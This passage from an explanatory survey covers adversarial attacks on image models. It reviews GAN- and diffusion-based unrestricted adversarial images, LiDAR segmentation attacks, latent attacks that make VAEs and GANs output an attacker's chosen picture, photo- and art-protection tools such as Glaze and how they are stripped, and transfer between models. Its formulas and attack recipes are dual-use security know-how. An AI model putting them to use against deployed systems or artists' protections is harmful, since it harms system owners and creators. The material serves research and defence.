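An attacker can also fool a certified classifier with a perturbation larger than its proof covers. Song and colleagues compared this attack with their own. They raised the budget of projected gradient descent to 0.31 for Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier, where it succeeded 86.0% of the time, and to 0.2 for Kolter and Wong's, where it succeeded 83.5% of the time. They then showed workers one adversarial image and one real MNIST digit and asked which was artificial.

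| Classifier under attack | Large perturbations spotted | Generated images spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. The generated digits were clearly less conspicuous than heavily altered ones, but people still recognised them as artificial more than 75% of the time. Someone inspecting images for tampering might well notice such a digit, but someone who only needs to read it would probably read it correctly.

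### Did the images fool other classifiers?

Song and colleagues took the images they had made against the adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those workers had confirmed, and tested five other classifiers on them. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | New images | New images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
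| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues (certified) | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong (certified) | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without noise, the three uncertified classifiers labelled more than 92% of the images correctly. Even the undefended network with the same design as the attacked one was right 95.1% of the time. Most of these digits therefore have shapes that exploit weaknesses particular to the attacked network, rather than being hard for classifiers in general. The two certified classifiers made more errors, perhaps because their defences had made them somewhat worse at handling unusual handwriting.

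Adding noise increased the errors of four of the five classifiers, and Song and colleagues conclude that it generally improves transfer. But the noise, of up to 0.3 per pixel, is an ordinary perturbation, and three times the limit covered by Kolter and Wong's proof. Song and colleagues mention in their introduction that the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's classifier fell by 35.2 percentage points. The new shapes alone account for 13.9 of those points, and the rest appeared only with added noise.

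### Retraining the generator to attack

Song and colleagues search for a new latent vector for every image. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, changed the generator's weights instead, so that almost any latent vector would give an adversarial example. They start with an ordinary GAN that takes class labels and continue its training with an extra term. For a targeted attack, the term is

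(max over j ≠ t of zⱼ) − zₜ

where zⱼ are the attacked classifier's class scores. This is the same margin as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, applied to generated pictures. The usual GAN loss should keep the pictures realistic and in the requested class.

Simply adding the two losses ruined the training. When Dunn and colleagues started from random weights and compared the gradients of the two terms, they came to point in nearly opposite directions, so any step that made the pictures more deceptive also made them less realistic. Three changes reduced the conflict:

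1. They trained the GAN in the ordinary way first, so that the attack began from realistic pictures.
2. They passed each loss through a function that flattens out once the loss is low enough, and multiplied the results. An image that already fools the classifier then gains little from fooling it by a wider margin.
3. They used the combined loss only in a random share of the training steps and the ordinary GAN loss in the rest. Without this, nearly all the images soon fooled the classifier but looked noticeably unrealistic.

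The main tests used MNIST and five classifiers with certified defences. Online workers labelled images made to fool one of these classifiers, Kolter and Wong's, and saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that succeeded. Dunn and colleagues also tested an unmodified GAN, a comparison that Song and colleagues' paper lacks. It rarely produced images that the classifier got wrong. When it did, workers saw the intended digit in 66% of the untargeted cases and, on average, 58% of the targeted ones. Retraining the GAN therefore made misclassified images far more common and raised the share in which workers saw the intended digit by about 15 to 20 percentage points.

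Workers could also often tell that the pictures were artificial. When they had to find the generated digit among ten, they succeeded about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When shown one generated and one real image, they mistook the generated one for the real one 24% of the time, close to the 21.8% that Dunn and colleagues report for the earlier method.

To check that the generator wasn't copying its training data, the researchers took ten generated images that looked similar to training digits and measured the distance from each to the nearest real one. The smallest distance under the L-infinity norm was 0.838, more than eight times the certified budget of 0.1.

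After this training, the generator makes an image in one forward pass. Song and colleagues' search needs hundreds of passes through both the generator and the classifier. Dunn and colleagues calculate that their method is 400 to 2,000 times faster per image, not counting the retraining.

The two attacks differed more importantly when the classifier could learn from them. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly retrained their generator to fool a classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training data, and trained the classifier on the enlarged collection. The classifier learned to handle the old images, but even after 30 rounds, the newly retrained generator fooled it with more than 80% of its images. The same kind of training soon stopped Song and colleagues' attack, because their generator never changes and the classifier can learn the range of pictures it makes. However, people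 did not check the images in this experiment. An image counted as a success whenever the classifier disagreed with the intended label, so some of the later successes may be images that no longer looked like the intended digit.

### From digits to ImageNet

Dunn and colleagues then applied their method to BigGAN, the leading generator of ImageNet pictures at the time, and attacked the classifier ResNet-152. After 40 training steps, ResNet-152 misclassified more than 99% of the generated pictures. Targeted attacks were harder, typically needing about 100 steps before the classifier assigned more than 10% of the pictures to a chosen class such as "slug", "orange" or "church".

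The pictures also became much worse. Their Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12. This automatic measure is higher when a standard classifier recognises the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. Dunn and colleagues compare the drop to going from slightly better than the best generators of mid-2018 back to the best of mid-2017, and speculate that longer training might restore some of the quality.

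Dunn and colleagues did not ask workers to label the ImageNet pictures. A low Inception Score suggests that many of the pictures no longer clearly show any class, and an error on such a picture is not an adversarial example by either paper's definition. Their selected examples show that targeted attacks with BigGAN can work, but the 10% rate is only an upper limit on how often the attacks produced a picture that people would label as intended.

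### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models later replaced GANs in most of this work because they train more stably and make better images. They also build each image over many denoising steps, which gives an attacker many chances to intervene. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses an existing diffusion model and changes only how it generates images.

The first part denoises the picture in the direction of the source class. The model estimates the noise twice, once with the class label (e₁) and once without it (e₀), and exaggerates the difference:

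e = (1 + g) · e₁ − g · e₀

where g sets the strength. If the source class is "dog", subtracting this noise makes the picture look more like a dog. Call the result x̄. The second part moves it slightly towards the target class:

x̄ + a · σ² · ∇ log pₜ(x̄)

Here pₜ is the attacked classifier's probability for the target, σ² is the variance of the fresh noise at that step, and a is the strength of the attack, which Huang and Tang set to 0.3. The next denoising step removes some of what doesn't look like a natural dog, the gradient adds another push, and so on for up to 1,000 steps. When the picture is finished, the attack nudges the starting noise in the direction that made the target class more likely and repeats the process, three times in all.

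Classifiers learn from clean pictures, but most of the intermediate ones are full of noise. Huang and Tang's version for face recognition deals with this by first estimating the clean picture and taking the gradient there. For ordinary classifiers, they apply the gradient to the noisy picture directly.

An attacker can also supply a reference photograph. A saliency map marks the regions that matter most when the classifier recognizes the source class. At every step, the method blends a suitably noisy copy of the photograph into those regions.

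Huang and Tang made images to fool several ImageNet classifiers and tested them on nine others. The table compares their results with those of AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion attack by Dai, Liang and Xiao, and of projected gradient descent.

| Classifier used to make the images | ScoreAdv, same classifier | ScoreAdv, nine others | AdvDiff, nine others | Projected gradient descent, nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
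| ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| VGG19 | 100% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 20.8% |
| Inception v3 | 93.4% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 18.9% |
| ViT-B | 88.7% | 57.3% | 50.3% | 25.0% |

Both diffusion attacks transferred about twice as well as projected gradient descent. ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff is less certain. With VGG19, the lead comes largely from two networks that share an unusual design, the MLP-Mixer, and it shrinks from 7.2 percentage points to 2.7 without them. Huang and Tang also don't make clear whether a transfer counted only if the second classifier assigned the chosen class or whether any wrong label was enough, which would be a much easier test.

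They measured image quality with four automatic scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. ScoreAdv scored 44.9, the next best method 45.4, and projected gradient descent 72.7. AdvDiff is missing from this comparison. The other three scores measure how closely a picture matches a reference photograph. Good results on them show that the attack stayed near an existing image, so they provide little evidence about entirely new pictures.

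Huang and Tang's definition of success also omits human judgment. Song and colleagues required the classifier to disagree with the label that people give. Huang and Tang require only that the generator was given the label "dog" and the classifier output the target class. The two definitions agree if the diffusion model always draws what its label specifies, even while a classifier's gradient pushes it towards the target class. But other researchers use such gradients to make diffusion models draw a chosen class, so a strong enough push towards "fire engine" could put parts of a fire engine in the picture. FID would not reveal this, since a realistic fire engine also scores well.

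### A faster method that stays close to the photograph

*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also uses a diffusion model, but it alters an existing image within an L-infinity limit, so the results are ordinary perturbed images. The attacks are untargeted. The method starts from a noisy version of the photograph and adds gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss. It does this in only 3 to 20 of the denoising steps, around the point where the noise starts to take on the structure of a picture. Maps of important regions determine where in each colour channel the gradient steps are applied. An image took 12 seconds, or 6.6 if the process stopped early, compared with 125 for an earlier diffusion attack.

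On faces from a high-resolution version of CelebA, intervening in five steps changed a classifier's answer about gender for 99.6% of images, while three steps did so for 77.8%. On ImageNet, images made against VGG caused errors on 70.6% of attempts with ResNet, 95.0% with ShuffleNet and 97.8% with SqueezeNet. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure to ShuffleNet by mistake.)

Oddly, images made against ResNet fooled ResNet itself 68.8% of the time but fooled SqueezeNet 96.4% of the time. An attack normally works best on the model it was made with. Projected gradient descent followed that pattern here, fooling ResNet 100% of the time and SqueezeNet 52.6%. Roy and colleagues suggest that their images preserve some of the features that the original model relies on. Alternatively, the diffusion model's processing may degrade the images in a way that small networks such as SqueezeNet handle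 badly, even without the attack. Measuring the error rate on images processed the same way without an attack would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Laser scans of streets

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), by Bouras, Makris and colleagues, uses scans from the laser scanners (LiDAR) of self-driving cars instead of photographs. A range image arranges a scan as a grid of 64 by 1,024 pixels, each holding the distance to the nearest surface in that direction. A segmentation network then labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on.

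The diffusion model takes a map with the correct label of each pixel and generates a matching scan. It runs for 50 steps, and the attack begins halfway through, after the overall scene has formed. From then on, each step also moves the latent vector a fixed distance in the direction that raises the segmentation network's error. Only the starting noise is random, so the researchers can generate each scene with and without the attack and attribute any difference to it.

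They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union. For each class, this score is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The scores are then averaged over classes. At medium strength, the attack lowered the mean score by 46.8% for the network that guided it and by 40.1% for a second network. One targeted attack aimed to make the network label road as sidewalk. The network labelled 35.8% of the road pixels as sidewalk, 13.1% as something else and 51.1% as road.

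The percentages are relative to very low starting scores. On generated scans without any attack, the first network scored 9.19 out of 100 and the second 18.91. Bouras and colleagues attribute these low scores to the networks having been trained on real scans. But the scores would also be low if the generator didn't follow its label map closely, and then some of the "errors" would be correct labels for a badly generated scene. The results for common classes are more convincing. The attack lowered the first network's score from 65.7 to 48.2 for roads and from 42.1 to 5.8 for cars.

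The comparison with ordinary perturbations is also less favourable than the paper suggests. Bouras and colleagues point out that their attack transferred better than SegPGD, a version of projected gradient descent for segmentation, when SegPGD had a budget of 0.004. With a budget of 0.016, SegPGD did better on every count:

| Attack | Drop, guiding network | Drop, second network | Distance from real scans |
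|---|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion, medium strength | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guided diffusion, high strength | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, budget 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, budget 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

The last column is a version of FID for range images, and scans generated without an attack scored 106.9. By the paper's own measures, adding a small perturbation to a finished scan was a stronger attack than guided diffusion and scored at least as well on realism. Bouras and colleagues did not test realism with people. Few people could judge a range image, so a human check like the one that worked for digits would need experts, or a way to compare the generated distances directly with the label map.

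## Can a generative model be made to output an image of the attacker's choosing?

The attacks described so far were on models that return labels or scores. A generative model returns an image, so an attacker can try to choose the whole image. The method for doing this grew out of work on classifiers, which also turn an image into a shorter list of numbers before producing a label.

### Copying another image's activations

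Most attacks on a classifier aim at its output. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the layers before it. They took two photographs, a source x and a guide g, and altered the source until a chosen layer produced nearly the same activations (the numbers it passes on to the next layer) as it did for the guide. If φ(x) stands for those activations, the attack is

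minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ

with δ usually set to 10 brightness steps. No class appears in the formula. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) presents the method as Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack with a hidden layer in place of the output.

On Caffenet, a network very similar to AlexNet, the attack reduced the distance between the two photographs' activations in the last hidden layer to an average of 12% of its original value. In the second convolutional layer, which is much closer to the pixels, the distance fell only to 66%. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, Caffenet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Five other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

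The altered images that Sabour and colleagues made had activations similar to those of ordinary photographs. An attack on the label doesn't guarantee this, because it only has to push an image across a boundary between classes. In 71 of 100 pairs, the three training images with activations closest to the altered image's were also the three closest to the guide's. The researchers then used an existing technique to turn activations back into pictures. The pictures recovered from an altered image's upper-layer activations resembled the guide, although the altered image itself still looked like the source.

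The attack also worked on networks with random weights, so the researchers suspect that the architecture is partly responsible, not just the training. They then replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image. The best perturbation for that approximation reduced the distance to the guide by no more than 20%, so near-linearity alone doesn't seem to explain why the attack works.

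The method had trouble with low-resolution images and handwritten characters, which were the kinds of images used in the first attacks on generative models. For some of these images, Sabour and colleagues had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible.

### Attacking a shared compression model

A VAE's decoder turns a latent vector into an image, so an attacker who controls the vector also controls the image. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how an attacker might profit from this. A sender and a receiver share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes each picture and transmits only the latent vector, which the receiver decodes. The attacker can't tamper with the transmission but has a copy of the VAE, and uses it to make a slightly altered picture of a kitten, which they post on a web page. The sender likes the picture and sends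 it to the receiver, whose decoder turns the latent vector into an image of a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

The sender and receiver may also be the same person, who compresses a picture and opens it later. Another possible target is a surveillance system that compresses video before analysing it. Kos and colleagues did not attack a working compression product, although other researchers had already proposed compression schemes based on neural networks.

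All three of their attacks look for an altered image x* that minimises

λ · ‖x* − x‖ + loss(x*)

where x is the original and λ sets the cost of changing it. They differ in the loss. Below, enc and dec are the encoder and the decoder, and xₜ is a target picture.

- **Classifier attack:** loss = −log pₜ(enc(x*)). The attacker leaves the VAE as it is, trains a small classifier on its latent vectors, and attacks that classifier in the usual way. Here pₜ is the classifier's probability for the target class.
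- **VAE-loss attack:** loss = KL(q(z|x*) ‖ p(z)) + H(dec(enc(xₜ)), dec(enc(x*))). This is the VAE's own training loss, with the target's reconstruction as the desired output. The KL divergence measures how far the latent distribution q for x* is from the standard normal p, and H is the cross-entropy between the two reconstructed pictures.
- **Latent attack:** loss = ‖enc(x*) − zₜ‖, where zₜ = enc(xₜ). This is Sabour and colleagues' attack with the latent vector as the chosen layer.

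In the latent attack, zₜ can also be the average of many latent vectors. An attacker who wants a thin, slanted 7 but has no picture of one could average the vectors of several thin 7s and several slanted ones.

Kos and colleagues concentrated on the VAE-GAN, a VAE that is also trained with a GAN's discriminator, because its reconstructions are sharper. The table gives the mean L2 size of the changes and the time needed to alter 1,000 images.

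| Attack | MNIST, size | MNIST, time | SVHN, size | SVHN, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 s | 1.77 | 274 s |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 s | 2.36 | 895 s |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 s | 2.80 | 242 s |

The VAE-loss attack takes about three times as long because it runs the decoder at every step. None of these changes is small. On MNIST, a change of 2.96 typically shifts every pixel by about 27 brightness steps, and is about 1.7 times what Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to make their own MNIST classifier output a randomly chosen class. Random noise of comparable size did not noticeably change the models' output images.

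### Fooling the classifier but missing the picture

The classifier attack on MNIST nearly always fooled the added classifier, which assigned every altered image to the target for eight of the ten target digits. But the decoder often produced something other than the target. When the target was a 4, most reconstructions looked like a 5 and hardly any like a 4.

To count such failures automatically, Kos and colleagues ran the decoder's output back through the encoder and classified the resulting latent vector. By this measure, the classifier attack produced a 0 for 29% to 90% of images, depending on the original digit. The latent attack, which aimed at the average latent vector for 0, did so for 96% to 100%. When the target was 4, the classifier attack never succeeded, and the latent attack succeeded for 54% to 100% of images.

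Their explanation is that the added classifier confidently labels latent vectors unlike any from the training data, and the decoder can't turn these vectors into sensible pictures. Such vectors fool this classifier in the same way that fooling images fool an image classifier.

The latent attack's success also depended on the target. When the target was one randomly chosen picture of an 8, none of the altered images came out as an 8, whatever the original digit. Between 12% and 100% did when the target was the average vector of all the 8s. Kos and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the VAE-GAN may have reconstructed that one 8 badly.

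They also report that the latent attack and the VAE-loss attack gave identical results on MNIST when aimed at the same pictures, which they say was to be expected. The figures agree to two decimal places for all 90 pairs of digits. Two different losses would be unlikely to agree so closely, so one table may have been copied by mistake. Another table for the VAE-loss attack has similar but not identical figures, and the broader finding that both attacks work on MNIST probably stands.

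On the house numbers in SVHN, the latent attack worked much better than the VAE-loss attack. Both aimed to make the model output a 0. About 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros after the latent attack, but only about 5 could pass for one after the VAE-loss attack. The researchers found no setting at which the classifier attack worked at all. The latent attack is less impressive in a closer look at 12 images, because an alert sender might have noticed the changes to four of them. The decoder produced a 0 for 11 of the 12, but two of the altered inputs already looked like a 0, and two others looked like either the original digit or a 0, depending on whether one focused on the light or the dark areas.

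On CelebA faces, the order was reversed. Most reconstructions after the latent attack resembled the target face well, but the VAE-loss attack did even better with slightly smaller changes (8.98 against 9.78). The researchers judged these results by eye because faces have no natural classes. Their conclusion that the latent attack was consistently the best doesn't fit their results on faces.

### A steady trade-off

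Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, built a very similar latent attack at about the same time and came away with the opposite impression. Their attack minimises

Δ(enc(x + d), enc(xₜ)) + C · ‖d‖

where d is the perturbation and Δ compares the two latent distributions by their KL divergence. They also tested ordinary autoencoders, which produce a single latent vector instead of a distribution, and used the L2 distance for those.

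Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of C on each of 25 pairs of pictures and plotted the distance between output and target against the size of the perturbation, because a reconstructed picture does not flip at a particular value of C as a label does. Perturbations of the size that fools classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. As the perturbation grew, the output moved towards the target at a nearly constant rate until the latent vectors matched, after which larger perturbations brought it no closer. With some hand-tuning, they found settings at which the altered input still resembled the original and the output approached the target. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and MNIST models were much more resistant than SVHN models.

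The researchers had hoped for a sudden change like the one in classifiers, so they ran the same experiment on classifiers. The target class's probability did jump, but its logit rose in nearly a straight line, as Carlini and Wagner also found. Suppose there are two classes, and the target's logit rises steadily from 4 below the other's to 4 above it as the perturbation grows to full size. The target's probability is then 2% at the start, 12% a quarter of the way, 50% halfway, 88% at three quarters and 98% at the end.

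Tabacof and colleagues conclude that the softmax function helps the attacker. That seems only partly right, since even without softmax the label changes halfway, as soon as the target's logit is higher. The more important difference is that a target label only needs the highest score, while an attacker who gets halfway to a target picture has only a blurred or mixed picture.

### Why the two papers disagree

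Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured success. Kos and colleagues counted an MNIST attack as successful if a classifier recognised the target digit in the output. Tabacof and colleagues measured how close the output came, pixel by pixel, to a specific target image. A slightly blurred 0 of the wrong thickness is a full success by the first measure but only a partial one by the second.

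The two groups also had different standards for a small change. Tabacof and colleagues compared their perturbations with those that fool classifiers and found them large by comparison. Kos and colleagues chose a penalty λ that gave good reconstructions, and their changes were large too. The two groups mostly agree that an attacker can usually make the decoder output the target image if visible changes to the input are allowed.

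The models also differed. Kos and colleagues used latent vectors of 50 numbers for MNIST and 1,024 for SVHN, while Tabacof and colleagues used 20 and 100. Latent size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because it had little effect in later experiments on other VAEs with between 4 and 128 latent numbers. The VAE-GAN's sharper pictures may matter more, since a sharp digit is easier to recognise.

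Researchers also disagreed about attacking the output directly. Tabacof and colleagues tried to minimise the distance between the output and the target picture, but only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues thought this sounded like their VAE-loss attack, which worked well on MNIST and faces but failed for them too on SVHN.

### Scoring the whole trade-off

Two of those three researchers and a new colleague later replaced inspection by eye with a single score in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018). They plotted the remaining distance to the target against the size of the perturbation, scaled both axes from 0 to 1, and took the area under the curve. On this scale, a perturbation of size 1 is large enough to replace the original with the target picture.

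If the output approaches the target in a straight line and reaches it at a perturbation of 0.5, the region is a triangle with an area of 0.25. A model whose output never moves towards the target scores 1. The researchers multiplied the scores by 100 and averaged them over 20 pairs of images from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. The table compares two simple VAEs with DRAW, a model that builds an image in several steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on one small part at a time.

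| Model | Attack on the latent vector | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

The simple VAEs scored close to the triangle in the example, so reaching the target took a change about half as large as the difference between the two pictures. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report that no attack reproduced the target well without immediately visible changes to the input.

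They also conclude that DRAW is much more resistant, and that both its repeated steps and its attention mechanism help. The second column weakens that conclusion, because an attacker would pick whichever attack works better. Under the attack on the output, DRAW with 16 steps and no attention was no more resistant than a plain VAE. With attention, DRAW was still the most resistant model, but by a much smaller margin than its score of 95 suggests.

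### Making a VAE harder to attack

None of these papers tried to defend a VAE. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) began by noting that an attacker needs a small change in the picture to produce a large change in the latent vector, or a small change in the latent vector to produce a large change in the output. Both are easy if the model works like a lookup table, with nearly exact codes that are unrelated to their neighbours, so that two very different faces can have almost the same code.

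Noise in the encoder counteracts this. If the encoder spreads each picture over a wider region of latent space, the regions overlap, and the decoder can only do well if nearby vectors give similar pictures. Ordinary VAE training adds some noise, but evidently not enough. The simplest remedy is the β-VAE, which multiplies the regularisation term in the training loss by a number β greater than 1. This makes the reconstructions considerably worse, so Willetts and colleagues instead penalised the total correlation:

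KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · … )

Here q(z) is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole training set, and q(z₁), q(z₂) and so on are the distributions of the individual entries. The term is zero when the entries are independent. Other researchers had introduced it to make each entry represent one understandable property, such as the angle of a face. Willetts and colleagues found that the term made VAEs more robust even when the entries didn't come to represent such properties.

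On three collections of images (simple shapes, chairs and computer-generated faces), a heavier penalty kept the latent attack much further from its target. Past a certain point, increasing the penalty often made the attack easier again, because training put less weight on reconstructing images well.

To recover picture quality, the researchers moved to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latent vectors. The penalty did not help at first. They suspect this is because the decoder in the simplest design builds the picture from the bottom layer alone, so an attacker has to control only that layer. They connected the decoder to every layer and called the result Seatbelt-VAE. In one example, they tried to turn an image of the actor Hugh Jackman into one of the magazine editor Anna Wintour. An ordinary VAE's output looked substantially like Wintour. A single-layer VAE with the penalty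 reproduced neither person well, while Seatbelt-VAE's output still looked like Jackman.

A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one, so Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) looked for guarantees in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*. They defined a criterion, r-robustness, and derived a margin for a given input within which any perturbation leaves the reconstruction similar to the one produced without it. Models trained with disentangling methods, which include the total-correlation penalty, also scored well on this criterion.

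*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) suggests that distance in latent space can be a misleading measure of robustness. It tests β-VAEs on small pictures of clothing. As β rose, the altered inputs stayed closer to the originals in latent space, but their reconstructions were still closer to the target than to the original, and the changes to the input were no easier to see. Willetts and colleagues' clearest results, for the total-correlation penalty, are also distances in latent space, so they may overstate how much the final pictures improved.

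The same paper attacks NVAE, a much larger hierarchical model, using 45 pairs of celebrity photographs. It measures similarity with a score that is 1 for identical pictures. When the attack matched only the top two levels of latent variables, the altered photographs scored 0.97 against the originals. NVAE's output scored 0.65 against the target's reconstruction and 0.25 against the original's. Matching eight levels worked less well, with corresponding output scores of 0.42 and 0.46. The paper suggests that the lower levels hold fine details, which are less useful to the attacker.

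These changes are much less conspicuous than those Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues needed in 2018, although no volunteers checked whether people could see them. NVAE's failure does not contradict the results for Seatbelt-VAE, because NVAE has no total-correlation penalty. But its failure shows that a better generative model with many latent layers is not automatically harder to attack.

### Inputs that make a GAN draw anything

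With a GAN, the attacker can choose the latent vector directly, and no one can spot a malicious vector by eye because it looks like any other list of random numbers. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) describes a hypothetical website that draws cartoon faces from latent vectors sent by its visitors. An attacker who finds the right vector could make the site produce and display an offensive picture under its owner's name.

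The search follows the gradient of

d(x, G(z)) + ρ(z)

where x is the picture the attacker wants, G is the generator and d is the mean squared error over the pixels. The penalty ρ gets the attack past a site that first tests whether z looks like a genuine random vector. It compares the average of the entries of z, the average of their squares, and so on up to the fourth or sixth power, with the values expected from truly random entries.

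Pasquini and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, on SVHN and on MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds, then tried to make them reproduce 128 pictures of other things, including faces, shoes and handwritten letters from many alphabets. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the CIFAR-10 generator's typical error per pixel value was about 0.06 with 512 latent numbers and about 0.10 with 100. A separate generator trained only on celebrity faces could produce an MNIST digit.

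Between 99% and 100% of the attack's vectors passed the statistical test. The researchers set the test to reject 5% of genuine vectors, so the attack's vectors passed slightly more often than genuine ones would. The test measures how often each value occurs among a vector's entries and ignores their order, but the generator produces a different picture when the entries are reordered. An attacker can therefore keep the same mix of values and still search through a vast number of pictures.

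The attack failed on the generator trained on coloured digits, whose typical error was about 0.21 even with 512 latent numbers. The error was larger when the training pictures were less varied. A generator trained only on digits against plain backgrounds may not be able to produce the textures of a face. But a different GAN design, based on residual networks, resisted the attack even when trained on the more varied pictures in CIFAR-10.

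Some generators take a class label, but fixing the label did not stop the attack. If the site's owner set it to "frog", the attacker could still find a vector that produced a shoe, with somewhat larger errors. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting the finished picture would be a better defence than testing the vector.

### Protecting photographs and artwork

The encoder attack returned as a way to protect photographs from editing by latent diffusion models. These models, such as Stable Diffusion (2022), remove noise from a VAE's latent vectors instead of from pixels. Anyone who edits a photograph with one normally has to send it through the VAE's encoder first, so the photograph's owner can spoil the edit by altering the photograph before publishing it.

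Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues built PhotoGuard on this idea in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). Its simpler version is the latent attack with a fixed budget:

minimise ‖enc(x + r) − zₜ‖² subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

The target zₜ can be the latent vector of a plain grey picture. The diffusion model then starts from a code that contains little information about the real photograph, and the edited picture looks unrealistic. A stronger version of the attack backpropagates from the final image through the denoising steps. It needs far more computation, for the same reason that Kos and colleagues' VAE-loss attack was slow.

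Glaze, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects artists against people who train a diffusion model on a few of their works to imitate their style. The program makes a copy of the artwork in a clearly different style, then alters the original, within a limit on visible change, so that an encoder gives it nearly the same features as the copy. A model trained on the altered works should learn the copy's style instead of the artist's. In surveys by its developers, most artists judged that Glaze had disrupted the imitation.

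The protection has to work under harder conditions than an ordinary attack, in which the attacker can try again after a failure. Once others have downloaded a picture, the artist cannot recall it, and an imitator can process it in any way and wait for better tools. Artists also can't use much stronger perturbations, because those would spoil the work they want to show.

Independent researchers have found ways to defeat these tools. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar programs in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). Simple, widely available steps, such as adding a little noise and then enlarging the picture with an upscaling model, removed most of the protection. Their study with human judges found that imitators could get around all three programs. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, a network trained to detect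 protective perturbations in a picture and subtract them. Anyone can make the protected pictures needed to train such a network by running a publicly available protection program on their own images.

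## Does an image made to fool one model fool others?

An attacker who can't inspect a model can make an adversarial image using a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then try it on the original model. If the image fools that model too, the adversarial example has transferred. To measure transfer, researchers make a set of images to fool one model, test them on another, and count the errors. The result depends heavily on whether they count any wrong label or only the label the attacker chose.

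### Different networks and different training data

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to measure this in deep networks. They used MNIST and counted any wrong label as an error. Images made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Images made against the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network 6.6% of the time. Random noise somewhat larger than these perturbations caused no errors on either network. Some of their other error rates can be mistaken for evidence that the images fool other models. For example, a heavily penalised linear classifier got 21.1% of the images made against the 100-unit network wrong, but it already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong.

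To test whether the same altered images fooled different networks because the networks had shared training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of test images altered just enough to fool the first, compared with 2.4% of images with noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by about 60%, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. Sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design in this test, since the enlarged perturbations produced a 98% error rate in a network of a different design trained on the same half as the first.

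The size of the perturbation affects whether the image also fools a second network. The smallest change that fools the first network moves the image just past that network's boundary between two classes, and the second network's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place.

### Making a surrogate, and perturbations that fit any image

Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker can build a surrogate for a remote model by generating images, sending them to the remote model for labels, and training a new network on the results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, note that this worked against machine-learning services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. They add that the attackers had controlled the remote models' training data, and that the images were small pictures of digits and traffic signs.

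Also in 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a universal perturbation, one that works on most images, for each ImageNet network they examined. These perturbations also caused errors on other networks, so an attacker can prepare one before seeing the photograph or the model. Their study covered only untargeted attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues later tested targeted attacks, but their results were for the network used in training.

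### Errors transfer, but chosen labels rarely do

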